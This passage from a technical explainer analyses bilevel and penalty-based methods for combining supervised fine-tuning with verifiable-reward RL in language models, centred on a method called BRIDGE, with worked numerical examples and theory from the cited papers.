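Breaking ties in the expert's favour could be valuable, because unsound reasoning can still reach the correct final answer and pass an automatic check. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. They measured causal importance by cutting the reasoning short at each point and checking how much the probability of the model's answer changed.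 They measured sufficiency by asking a second model for the answer, with and without the original question, and checking whether the reasoning alone led to the same result. During RLVR, causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, they then tried SFT on a few expert traces before RL, supervising the reasoning but not the final answers. With 64 traces, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose, so the policies being compared did not have equal reward. In a separate experiment, adding either measure to the reward improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same as with ordinary RLVR, so policies with similar accuracy can reason very differently.

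*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a much smaller experiment. A model with half a billion parameters produced valid reasoning traces 40% of the time when rewarded only for its answer, and 60% of the time when rewarded mostly for the individual steps.

RL alone does not break ties in the expert's favour. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that an idealised policy-gradient method with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the full-reward policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. If any distribution is possible, that is the starting policy with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if the starting policy gives 10% to the pairs solution, 50% to the formula and 40% to the wrong solution, training ends with 17% on the pairs, 83% on the formula and nothing on the wrong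 solution.

Their proof treats training as a series of projections, where each step reweights the policy's answers by reward and fits a policy to the result. Plain gradient ascent on softmax scores helps the expert trace even less, because it favours whichever correct solution is already common. When training follows the exact gradient in very small steps from the same start, the pairs drop to about 3% by the time the wrong solution drops to 1%.

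Staying close to the starting policy can also help a model keep its earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot more the further training moved them from their original policy, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. Choosing the most expert-like policy could therefore improve reasoning on one task but worsen performance on others, and neither of BRIDGE's objectives directly measures that loss.

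### When some of the expert traces are wrong

Suppose now that half the expert traces for a question are the correct pairs and half are the wrong solution, still with $\beta = 0$. The SFT objective for this question is

$$J_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \tfrac12 \log \pi(\text{pairs}) + \tfrac12 \log \pi(\text{wrong})$$

A policy with full reward never writes the wrong solution, so the second logarithm is minus infinity. The exact problem allows only policies with full reward, so every allowed policy gives the leader the same infinitely bad score.

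One wrong trace also stops the leader from breaking ties on every other question, because $J_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is an average over the dataset and a single term of minus infinity makes the whole average minus infinity. A correct trace has the same effect if the checker rejects it, for example because it exceeds the length limit for rollouts. Running the checker on the expert traces before training and discarding those that fail would prevent this.

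The equally weighted sum $J_{\mathrm{RL}} + J_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ stays finite. The formula earns reward but no credit for imitation, so at the maximum it gets no probability. If $a$ is the probability of the pairs, the sum is

$$a + \tfrac12 \log a + \tfrac12 \log(1 - a)$$

and its derivative is zero when $2a^2 = 1$. The policy therefore settles at 0.707 for the correct trace and 0.293 for the wrong one. RL alone would reach 100% accuracy on this question, whereas the sum stops at 71%.

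The exact problem's constraint prevents wrong traces from lowering accuracy, but the SFT objective then no longer gives any guidance. A slightly inexact solution avoids this loss of guidance. If the policy writes the wrong solution once in a thousand attempts, it loses 0.001 of reward, and the SFT objective for the question rises from minus infinity to about −3.5.

With a positive $\beta$, the exact value is finite but can be extreme. It would be about −5,000 for this question at BRIDGE's setting and with a uniform reference policy.

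This example also falls outside the standard theory of penalty methods, which replace the constraint with a term in the objective that penalises violations. Shen and colleagues guarantee that a small violation of the constraint changes the leader's best value only slightly, assuming that the leader's objective has a bounded slope in the follower's variable and that the follower always has a best response. If the follower's variable is the probabilities, the slope of the logarithm is unbounded near zero. If it is the softmax scores, the slope is bounded, but no finite scores give the full reward, so no best response exists.

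### What would give the leader influence

The leader gains influence if the follower cannot cancel its choice, and one way to ensure this is to limit what the follower can change. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, a uniform reference policy and only correct expert traces, suppose that RL could adjust only the score of the wrong solution. The leader would then control the balance between the pairs and the formula, and it would choose the pairs almost exclusively.

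A leader that controls the reward also has real influence, because no change to $\theta$ can undo a change to the reward. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, study problems in which the leader's variable alters the follower's reward or how its environment responds. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) derives the best policy for a reward with adjustable parameters. The formula is the same as before, except that the exponent contains those parameters, so changing them changes the best policy.

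The reference policy works similarly, since $\pi^*$ is proportional to it. Two-stage training changes the reference policy by using the SFT model as the reference for RL. Giving some of the follower's training questions more weight does not change an idealised policy's answers, because it solves each question separately. In a real network, the questions share the same parameters, so the choice of questions can matter.

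The table compares these options. The leader's choices in the last two rows are only examples, and stronger choices would make the pairs even more likely.

| What the leader controls | Pairs (expert) | Formula | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adapter that RL can cancel | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| The balance between pairs and formula, which RL cannot change | 88.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |
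| A reward bonus of 1 for the pairs | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| A reference policy of 80%, 10% and 10% | 87.6% | 10.9% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

In the second row, the leader's influence lowers accuracy. Concentrating on one correct solution moves the policy further from the uniform reference, which raises the KL penalty. The follower offsets part of that increase by producing the wrong solution more often. With a much smaller $\beta$, this drop in accuracy would almost disappear.

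The leader can also have influence if RL stops early. Suppose each gradient step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the optimum. If the adapter shifts the combined weights, 35% of that shift remains after ten steps and about 0.003% after a hundred. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* describes the same fading influence for starting points. However, if the RL objective is flat along some direction, no gradient removes the shift in that direction, so all of it remains. An adapter could therefore have a lasting effect on which of several tied policies RL reaches, because it changes where RL starts.

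The way training proceeds can matter even more than its starting point. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of running a bilevel method. A cold start retrains the follower from scratch after every change by the leader, whereas a warm start continues from the follower's current weights. In one experiment, the leader designed a single synthetic image, the follower trained a classifier on that image alone, and the leader's objective was the classifier's accuracy on real handwritten digits. Accuracy was 30.7% with cold starts and 90.8% with warm starts. But a classifier retrained from scratch on the final image from the warm-start run reached only 12.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

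The final image held almost none of the useful information, which the classifier had learned from a long series of changing images during training. A successful warm-start run is therefore not evidence that the leader has found a good solution to the exact problem.

BRIDGE also uses a warm start, since its weights $\theta$ carry over from one update to the next while the adapter changes. Its follower can adjust every weight, and its leader controls neither the reward nor the reference policy. Any influence the adapter has must therefore come from the path of training, before RL fully cancels it.

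## How can the problem be solved without second derivatives?

In BRIDGE's formulation, the adapter affects the SFT objective directly and also indirectly, by changing the weights that RL reaches. A gradient method for the adapter has to account for both effects, and the standard formula for the indirect effect contains second derivatives of the RL objective. BRIDGE avoids them with a penalty method. Penalty methods have firm theoretical guarantees, but these rest on assumptions that RL on language models mostly fails to meet.

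### Differentiating the follower's solution

In the generic problem, the leader chooses $x$ to minimise $f$ and the follower chooses $y$ to minimise $g$. Suppose the follower has a single best response $y^*(x)$. Its gradient $\nabla_y g$ is zero there and stays zero as $x$ changes and $y^*$ moves with it. Differentiating that condition shows how far the best response moves:

$$\frac{dy^*}{dx} = -\big[\nabla^2_{yy}\, g\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{yx}\, g$$

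The chain rule then gives the leader's full gradient, which researchers call the implicit gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(x, y^*(x)) \;+\; \Big(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_y f(x, y^*(x))$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2_{yy}\,g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$ with respect to every pair of the follower's variables. Its inverse gives the change in $y$ that would cancel a disturbance in the follower's gradient. For Stackelberg's two firms, $g$ is minus firm 2's profit, so the Hessian is the single number 2 and the mixed derivative is 1. The formula gives $-1/2$, so firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for each unit that firm 1 adds.

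A model with 3 billion weights has a Hessian with $9 \times 10^{18}$ entries, which would fill 18 exabytes at two bytes each. Algorithms therefore never store it, and instead solve a system of linear equations using repeated Hessian–vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes these products as a frequent bottleneck in large applications. In RL, the derivatives must also be estimated from samples, and Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that sampled states and rewards do not give efficient estimates of the second-order terms. The formula also needs an invertible Hessian, which a network lacks when many settings of its weights produce the same policy.

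The implicit gradient would be useless for BRIDGE's stated problem even if it required no computation. As derived in the previous section, the follower offsets any change in the adapter with an equal and opposite change in its own weights. The direct and indirect effects on the SFT objective therefore cancel, so the leader's gradient is zero for every adapter.

### Differentiating through the training steps

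Unrolling replaces the best response with the result of $T$ training steps, $y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha \nabla_y g(x, y_t)$, and applies the chain rule backwards through them. It needs no inverse and measures the effect of the training that actually took place. In the earlier example where each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, 35% of an adapter's shift remains after ten steps, so the unrolled gradient would be 35% of the direct gradient instead of zero.

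But each unrolled step already contains a gradient, so differentiating it still produces Hessian–vector products. The backward pass also needs every intermediate $y_t$, so memory grows with the number of steps. Shen and colleagues measured memory use on a data-cleaning task with images of handwritten digits, half of them randomly labelled. The leader learned how much weight to give each training image, and the follower trained a classifier on the weighted images. With a two-layer network, an unrolling method used 7,997 MB and their penalty method used 1,199 MB. The penalty method took about twice as long to reach its best accuracy, but reached 94.6%, compared with 87.5% for unrolling.

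Language models would need far more memory. Chen and colleagues trained on 8,500 problems twice, in about 133 batches of 128. At two bytes per weight, storing a 3-billion-weight model after each batch would take about 800 GB, not counting the network's intermediate results. One can recompute the stored values when needed, which takes time, or look back over only the last few steps, which ignores earlier effects. With RL, the calculation must also account for how the adapter changes the text the model samples.

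### Charging for the follower's shortfall

A penalty method lets the leader and follower variables move together and adds a cost for leaving the follower short of its optimum:

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; f(x,y) + \gamma\, p(x,y), \qquad p(x,y) = g(x,y) - v(x), \qquad v(x) = \min_{y'} g(x,y')$$

The penalty $p$ is the value gap, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily it counts. If RL could reach an objective of 0.80 with a given adapter and the current weights reach 0.72, the value gap is 0.08.

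The squared size of the follower's gradient, $\|\nabla_y g\|^2$, is also zero at a best response, but using it as the penalty would bring back second derivatives and can trap gradient descent at a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues show the second problem with the earlier example, in which $f = \sin^2(y - 2\pi/3)$, $g = y^2 + 2\sin^2 y$ and the right answer is $y = 0$. At $y = 2\pi/3$ the follower's gradient is about 2.46, but the derivative of its square is zero. Since $f$ is also at its minimum there, gradient descent can get stuck however large $\gamma$ is. The value gap still slopes towards zero at this point, so a large enough $\gamma$ moves $y$ away.

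A small penalty should guarantee that $y$ is close to a best response. Shen and colleagues therefore require $p$ to be a squared-distance bound, which means that it is never negative, is zero only at a best response, and satisfies

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(y, S(x)\big)^2 \le \rho\, p(x,y)$$

for some constant $\rho$, where $S(x)$ is the set of best responses. Without such a condition, $y$ could be nearly optimal for the follower and still be a long way from any exact optimum.

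The value gap meets this requirement if $g$ has a smoothly changing gradient and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

$$\|\nabla_y g(x,y)\|^2 \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\big(g(x,y) - v(x)\big)$$

The PL condition requires the follower's objective $g$ to have a large gradient wherever it is far from its best value. This rules out plateaus and poor local optima, but $g$ need not be convex and the follower may have several best responses. The same constant $\mu$ must work for every $x$ and $y$.

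### How strict the penalty must be

The main theorem links the penalised problem to a relaxed bilevel problem, in which the follower may fall short by a small amount. It assumes that $p$ is a squared-distance bound and that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in $y$. If

$$\gamma \ge L\sqrt{\rho/\delta}$$

then any global solution of the penalised problem leaves a value gap of at most $\delta$. No other point with a gap that small is better for the leader.

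In outline, the argument takes a solution of the penalised problem with value gap $p$ and replaces its $y$ with the nearest best response. This removes the penalty $\gamma p$. The distance moved is at most $\sqrt{\rho p}$, so $f$ rises by at most $L\sqrt{\rho p}$. Since the original point was optimal, the move cannot lower the penalised objective, so $\gamma p \le L\sqrt{\rho p}$ and therefore $p \le L^2\rho/\gamma^2$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the theorem's value of $\gamma$, which must be ten times larger to guarantee a gap a hundred times smaller.

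Gradient descent usually finds local solutions, which can be worse than the global one. Under the PL condition, Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for local solutions, with $\gamma$ larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$.

### An algorithm with two copies of the follower

The penalised objective contains $v(x)$, the follower's best value, and the leader needs its gradient. Since $v(x) = g(x, y^*(x))$, the chain rule gives

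$$\nabla v(x) = \nabla_x g(x,y^*) + \Big(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_y g(x,y^*)$$

At a best response $\nabla_y g$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the derivative of $y^*$ is no longer needed. This is a version of Danskin's theorem, a standard result on differentiating an optimal value. The derivative of $y^*$ remained in the implicit gradient because there it multiplied $\nabla_y f$, which is generally not zero. The chain-rule argument assumes that $y^*$ changes smoothly, but Shen and colleagues cite a proof that needs only the PL condition and a smooth $g$. Under those conditions, any best response gives the same gradient.

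We can check this with the two firms. Firm 2's best profit is $(12 - q_1)^2/4$, so at $q_1 = 6$ it falls at a rate of 3 per extra unit that firm 1 produces. Differentiating firm 2's profit with its output held at its best response of 3 gives the same rate. Holding its output at 4 would incorrectly give a rate of 4.

Shen and colleagues' algorithm, V-PBGD, uses this result. At each iteration it copies the current $y$ and trains the copy on $g$ alone for several steps, which produces an approximate best response $\hat y$. It then updates the main variables:

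$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\big[\nabla_x f(x,y) + \gamma\big(\nabla_x g(x,y) - \nabla_x g(x,\hat y)\big)\big]$$

$$y \leftarrow y - \alpha\big[\nabla_y f(x,y) + \gamma\,\nabla_y g(x,y)\big]$$

All of these are first derivatives. The main $y$ is a compromise between the two objectives, while $\hat y$ is used only to estimate how the follower's best value changes with $x$.

In theory, the inner loop can be short. Under the PL condition, each step shrinks the copy's remaining gap by at least a fixed fraction, so the number of inner steps needs to grow only as the logarithm of the iteration count. A stricter penalty (larger $\gamma$) slows the outer loop because it makes the objective more sharply curved, which requires smaller steps. In a test on a small non-convex problem, the number of outer iterations rose in proportion to $\gamma$, while the follower's gap fell as $1/\gamma^2$.

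An inaccurate $\hat y$ matters more as $\gamma$ grows, since the update multiplies its error by $\gamma$. Some newer methods drop the inner loop and update $\hat y$ alongside the other variables. *SGHA* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the errors in the follower's copies then evolve together with $x$, while the large penalty makes the problem harder to optimise. Its single-loop method assumes a strongly convex follower, a stricter condition than PL. *Overcoming Lower-Level Constraints in Bilevel Optimization* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) proves that a related method converges with one step on an auxiliary variable per iteration, but it assumes that the follower's problem is convex. *Efficient Penalty-Based Bilevel Methods* (2025) gives a "flatness" condition on the leader's objective that permits a smaller $\gamma$. None of these results covers a follower that trains a language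 model with RL.

### What the mixing weight λ implies

Shen and colleagues use a one-variable example to show that $\gamma$ really does have to grow as $\delta^{-1/2}$. The leader minimises $y$, and the follower minimises $y^2$. The follower allows only $y = 0$, so that is the exact answer. The penalised objective is $y + \gamma y^2$. Its derivative, $1 + 2\gamma y$, is zero at

$$y = -\frac{1}{2\gamma}$$

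which leaves a value gap of $1/(4\gamma^2)$. Keeping the gap below $\delta$ requires $\gamma \ge 1/(2\sqrt{\delta})$, so no general guarantee can let $\gamma$ grow more slowly than this.

Chen and colleagues write BRIDGE's relaxed problem with a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, as maximising $(1-\lambda)J_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda p$. Dividing by $1 - \lambda$ gives $J_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \gamma p$ with

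$$\gamma = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

The table applies this to the one-variable example and to the earlier example with three solutions. The three-solution example uses $\beta = 0.5$, a uniform reference policy and a correct expert trace, and its value gap is $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ by the identity in the previous section. The last column is this reference's own calculation.

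| λ | γ | Penalised answer for y | Follower's value gap | Probability of the expert's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 89.2% |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.056 | 0.0031 | 56.6% |
| 0.99 | 99 | −0.005 | 0.000026 | 47.9% |
| Exact problem | – | 0 | 0 | 46.8% |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the best value in BRIDGE's own tests, both penalised solutions are far from the exact ones. Chen and colleagues, citing Shen and Chen, state that the penalised weights differ from the exact bilevel optimum by an amount of order $1 - \lambda$. The first example fits this, with an error of $(1-\lambda)/(2\lambda)$, but the statement only describes the error as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The theorem above bounds only the distance from $y$ to the nearest best response to the $x$ in the penalised solution, and that $x$ may differ from the one in the exact solution.

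The error also depends on the scales of the two objectives. If the leader minimised $20y$ instead of $y$, the answer at $\lambda = 0.5$ would be −10. The scale of the SFT objective depends on whether an implementation sums or averages over tokens, so the same $\lambda$ can give a strict penalty in one implementation and a loose one in another.

A penalty based on the unsquared gradient would remove the error at a finite $\gamma$. In the one-variable example it gives $y + 2\gamma|y|$, which has its minimum at exactly $y = 0$ for any $\gamma$ above 0.5. Shen and colleagues prove this property for followers that satisfy the PL condition, and Zheng, Li and Li (2026), in *Exact-Penalty Prox-Linear Methods for Bilevel Optimization*, develop a version that sums the absolute values of the gradient's components. Both solvers still require second derivatives, because they differentiate the follower's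 gradient. Zheng and colleagues tested theirs on a linear regression problem.

For BRIDGE, the value-gap penalty has a more basic consequence. Under the previous section's assumptions, the best RL objective is the same for every adapter, so the first term of $p = \max_{\theta'} J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta', w) - J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta, w)$ is a constant. Dropping it leaves

$$\max_{\theta,\,w}\; (1-\lambda)\,J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta, w) + \lambda\,J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta, w)$$

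This is the ordinary weighted sum with $\mu = (1-\lambda)/\lambda$, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it is the plain sum that did worse than RL alone in Chen and colleagues' preliminary run. Solving the relaxed problem exactly would therefore give the bilevel method no advantage over the weighted sum. If BRIDGE does better, the cause must be how it trains, including its inexact estimate of the follower's best value.

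### Followers that solve RL problems

In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen and colleagues extend the approach to followers that solve RL problems. They note that the expected reward in RL is not known to satisfy the PL condition with a single constant, so the earlier theorems do not apply directly. They propose two penalties instead.

The value penalty is the gap between the best possible expected reward and the current policy's, as in BRIDGE. Its guarantee for global solutions needs no PL condition, but it needs the leader's objective to be bounded. If that objective varies by at most $C$, a policy whose penalty exceeds $C$ after multiplication by $\gamma$ cannot be a global solution, so the value gap is at most $C/\gamma$. Keeping the gap below $\delta$ takes a $\gamma$ of order $1/\delta$, compared with $\delta^{-1/2}$ for the previous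 penalty. For a gap of 0.01, $\gamma$ is $100C$.

The Bellman penalty measures how much the current policy loses by choosing worse actions. The value of each action in each situation assumes that the follower behaves optimally afterwards. The follower's objective must include a regularisation term, such as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. With a regularisation strength $\tau$ above zero, the penalty is strongly convex in the action probabilities, and a $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt{\tau\delta}$ is enough. However, computing the penalty requires the optimal action values.

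The PBRL algorithm has the same structure as V-PBGD. It finds a nearly optimal policy for the current $x$, uses that policy to estimate the gradient of the penalty, and updates both levels. The convergence proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, sufficiently smooth objectives and an accurate enough inner solution. The proof guarantees that the gradient of the penalised problem becomes small, up to an error from the inner solver, but not that the algorithm finds a global optimum.

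They tested PBRL in three settings:

- **Stackelberg games.** In ten random games with 100 states and five actions per player, both penalties earned the leader more than a method in which each player simply improved its own reward. The follower's gap fell to about zero.
- **Atari games learned from preferences.** The leader learned a reward from comparisons between clips of play, and the follower trained on that reward. PBRL scored higher than an established method on BeamRider and MsPacman. On Seaquest it reached a similar score with steadier training.
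- **Incentive design.** The leader adjusted the rewards of two opposing players in five random environments with ten states each. It achieved its own goal better than an earlier gradient method did.

In all three cases, the follower could not offset the leader's choice, so its best value depended on $x$ and the second gradient in the penalty was informative.

Zeng and colleagues state that the PL condition does not hold for RL under common ways of representing a policy. They add an entropy bonus to obtain a form of the condition, then gradually reduce the bonus. Their algorithm is guaranteed to bring the squared gradient below $\epsilon$ with on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples if the bonus is fixed, and $\epsilon^{-10}$ for the original problem without a bonus. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies these numbers by 8 and 1,024 respectively. As the bonus shrinks, the follower converges to the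 optimal policy with the highest entropy. In the three-solution example, that policy would divide its answers equally between the pairs and the formula, so SFT could not break the tie. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a grid world and on a small language model that learned to write happy tweets, again with a leader that controlled the reward.

### Where language-model training departs from the theory

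Even a softmax policy with one correct and one wrong answer violates the PL condition. Suppose that $\beta = 0$ and that one adjustable score sets the probability $p$ of the correct answer. The value gap is $1 - p$, and the gradient is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 50\%$, the squared gradient is 12.5% of the gap. At $p = 1\%$, the gap is near its maximum, but the squared gradient is only about 0.01% of it. This ratio falls to zero as $p$ does, so no single $\mu$ satisfies the condition. A KL penalty does not fix this, because the gradient still vanishes as $p$ approaches zero. GRPO receives no signal in the same region, because every rollout fails.

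PL may still hold over the policies that a particular run visits, if the model always has a reasonable chance of success. Nobody has proved this for a language model trained with RL. The leader's objective is also unbounded, because the log-probability of an expert trace has no lower limit.

Sampling noise increases the computation a strict penalty needs. Shen and colleagues' analysis of V-PBGD with sampled gradients contains an error term proportional to $\gamma^2/M$, where $M$ is the batch size. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises $\gamma$ from 1 to 9, so keeping this term constant would take batches 81 times as large. Keeping a second error term constant would take roughly 6,600 times as many inner steps. These are worst-case bounds, and real training may need much less, but they suggest why a loose penalty can work better in practice than one that approximates the exact problem more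 closely.

The analysis also assumes that sampled gradients are correct on average, but GRPO's do not average to the gradient of $J_{\mathrm{RL}}$. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives a question with a 1% success rate about five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, and clipping changes the update further. GRPO therefore optimises a somewhat different objective from the one in the value gap, and may not converge to the weights at which the Danskin-type result holds.

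BRIDGE keeps V-PBGD's second copy of the follower but replaces the inner loop with a single RL step, which is its largest departure from V-PBGD. Chen and colleagues report that RL alone took 6.1 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model on four A100 GPUs. Repeating such a run before each of 133 adapter updates would take more than a month. Even then, each run would go through every problem only twice and might not reach an optimum.

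## What does each training step of BRIDGE do?

BRIDGE trains three sets of weights. It trains the model's own weights $\theta$ with SFT and RL together. The auxiliary copy $\hat\theta$ is a second full set of model weights, trained with RL alone, that approximates the follower's best response. The adapter $w$ is the leader's variable and is attached to both $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$. This gives a joint model with weights $\theta + w$ and an RL-only model with weights $\hat\theta + w$. The adapter's update depends on the difference between the two models' RL objectives, which Chen and colleagues call the cooperative gain.

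### One iteration

Training begins with $\hat\theta = \theta$. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of questions with expert traces for SFT, and a batch of questions with final answers for RL.
2. Sample rollouts for the RL questions, check their answers, and use them to estimate the RL objective of both models.
3. Update the model's own weights with a mixture of the two gradients: $\;\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\big[(1-\lambda)\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta,w) + \lambda\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta,w)\big]$
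4. Update the auxiliary copy with RL alone: $\;\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\nabla_{\hat\theta} J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)$
5. Update the adapter: $\;w \leftarrow w + \eta\big[(1-\lambda)\nabla_w J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta,w) + \lambda\big(\nabla_w J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta,w) - \nabla_w J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)\big)\big]$

$\alpha$ is the learning rate for both full sets of weights, and $\eta$ is the learning rate for the adapter. (Chen and colleagues write $\beta$ for the adapter's rate, but here $\beta$ already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) Every gradient uses the weights from the start of the iteration, so the order of the three updates doesn't matter.

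*Learning Useful Supervision for Reinforcement Learning in Reasoning Models* describes the method as two nested loops, but in the algorithm each level takes one step per iteration.

After the last iteration, BRIDGE adds the adapter's matrix product to $\theta$ and discards the auxiliary copy, $\hat\theta$. During training, this copy of a 3-billion-weight model takes up an extra 6 GB of memory at two bytes per weight, plus whatever the optimiser stores for it.

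In Chen and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the SFT and RL questions come from the same pool, and the expert traces come from DeepSeek-R1. But the algorithm draws its SFT and RL batches separately, so if every rollout fails on a question, it does not ensure that the question's expert trace is used in the same iteration.

### Supervision reaches both sets of weights

In the exact bilevel problem, SFT adjusts only the adapter. In the relaxed problem, SFT also adjusts $\theta$, because the objective includes $J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta,w)$ and is optimised over $\theta$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the update to $\theta$ is the average of the SFT and RL gradients. Ordinary single-stage training on the plain sum of the two objectives would make the same update at half the learning rate, except that BRIDGE's model also includes the adapter.

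In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues describe a schedule in which $\lambda$ starts small and gradually rises, so that training moves from imitation towards RL. In their experiments, however, they keep $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5.

The adapter receives the same supervised gradient in compressed form. If $G$ is the gradient of an objective with respect to one full weight matrix, the update to $\theta$ uses $G$ itself. The adapter adds the product $BA$ to that matrix, so by the chain rule the gradient is $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$. Since $B$ normally starts at zero, so does the gradient for $A$, and only $B$ changes at first. The adapter can move the model in fewer directions than $\theta$ can, but it usually moves faster. Chen and colleagues set its learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the October 2025 version gives a general learning rate of $5 \times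 10^{-7}$.

Every expert trace in the batch enters both updates with weight $1-\lambda$, whether or not it helps RL, so none of the updates selects among the traces. In a summary for general readers, however, Chen and colleagues write that the teacher "only passes along the lessons that improve the AI's own problem-solving".

The adapter can change the supervision indirectly. Once it has made an expert trace probable, the SFT gradient on that trace shrinks, which gives RL more influence over $\theta$. This could be useful, but it happens whether or not the trace improved the reward.

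### Scoring two models on the same rollouts

BRIDGE uses one set of rollouts to score both the joint model and the RL-only model. This saves computation, because generating text takes much of the time in RL. It also makes the comparison less noisy, since both scores come from the same questions and samples.

Because the two models share rollouts and a rollout's reward depends only on its text, averaging the rewards would give both models the same score. The comparison therefore uses the probability each model assigns to each rollout. Suppose the joint model writes eight rollouts and one is correct, for an estimated accuracy of 12.5%. If the RL-only model assigns that correct rollout 1.1 times the probability that the joint model does, its estimated accuracy is 13.75%. The cooperative gain is then −1.25 percentage points, ignoring the KL penalty.

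This reweighting works well only while the two models are similar. If one model gives each token in a 1,000-token answer a 1% higher probability than the other does, their probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 21,000. GRPO avoids such extreme factors by reweighting token by token and clipping, but the result is no longer an accurate estimate of the RL-only model's accuracy. An answer that only the RL-only model would write may never appear in the sample.

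If all the rollouts for a question fail, both estimated accuracies and the cooperative gain are zero, and so is the gain's gradient, apart from the KL term. The gain therefore gives no information about which supervision would help on the questions that RL cannot solve, where expert traces should be most useful. The SFT terms still apply if the question's trace is in the SFT batch.

### The cooperative gain is a value gap with the sign reversed

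The analysis from here on, including the numerical examples, is this reference's own. It treats the gradients as exact unless stated otherwise.

BRIDGE estimates the value gap by using the auxiliary copy in place of the follower's best response:

$$\hat p(w,\theta) = J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\hat\theta, w) - J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta, w)$$

The cooperative gain is $J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta, w) - J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\hat\theta, w)$, or $-\hat p$, so reducing the penalty is the same as increasing the gain. But a penalty should fall to zero, while the gain, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the amount by which joint training outperforms RL alone, should be as large as possible.

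If the follower is exact, $\hat\theta$ maximises the RL objective for the current adapter. No other weights, including the jointly trained ones, can score higher, so the gain is at most zero. A gain of zero means that joint training has matched RL. If the gain is positive, the auxiliary copy has not reached the follower's optimum.

The meaning of the gain thus depends on how the auxiliary copy falls short, and Chen and colleagues describe the copy in two ways. In the text of the paper, $\hat\theta$ is one RL step ahead of the current $\theta$:

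$$\hat\theta = \theta + \alpha\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta,w)$$

In the algorithm, $\hat\theta$ starts equal to $\theta$ and is then updated from its own previous value. After a hundred iterations, this separately trained copy has taken a hundred RL steps of its own, while the one-step version is still a single step away from $\theta$. The paper does not specify which version produced the results. The code behind the experiments would show this, and the paper says code "will be available" in a repository named ChanLiang/BRIDGE.

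### An auxiliary copy one step ahead

For a small step, moving from $\theta$ to $\hat\theta$ raises the RL objective by about $\alpha\|\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{RL}}\|^2$. The cooperative gain is minus that amount, so it is negative wherever the RL gradient is nonzero. In this version, the size of the gain reflects how much the next RL step would improve the RL objective, not how much SFT helps.

The adapter's update contains the difference between two RL gradients, one at $\theta$ and one at $\hat\theta$. Since the two points are close together, a first-order expansion gives

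$$\nabla_w J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta,w) - \nabla_w J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\hat\theta,w) \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\nabla^2_{w\theta}J_{\mathrm{RL}}\,\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{w\theta}J_{\mathrm{RL}}$ contains the mixed second derivatives, which describe how the adapter's gradient changes when $\theta$ changes. Subtracting one gradient from the other has nearly the same effect as multiplying by this matrix, so BRIDGE never computes it.

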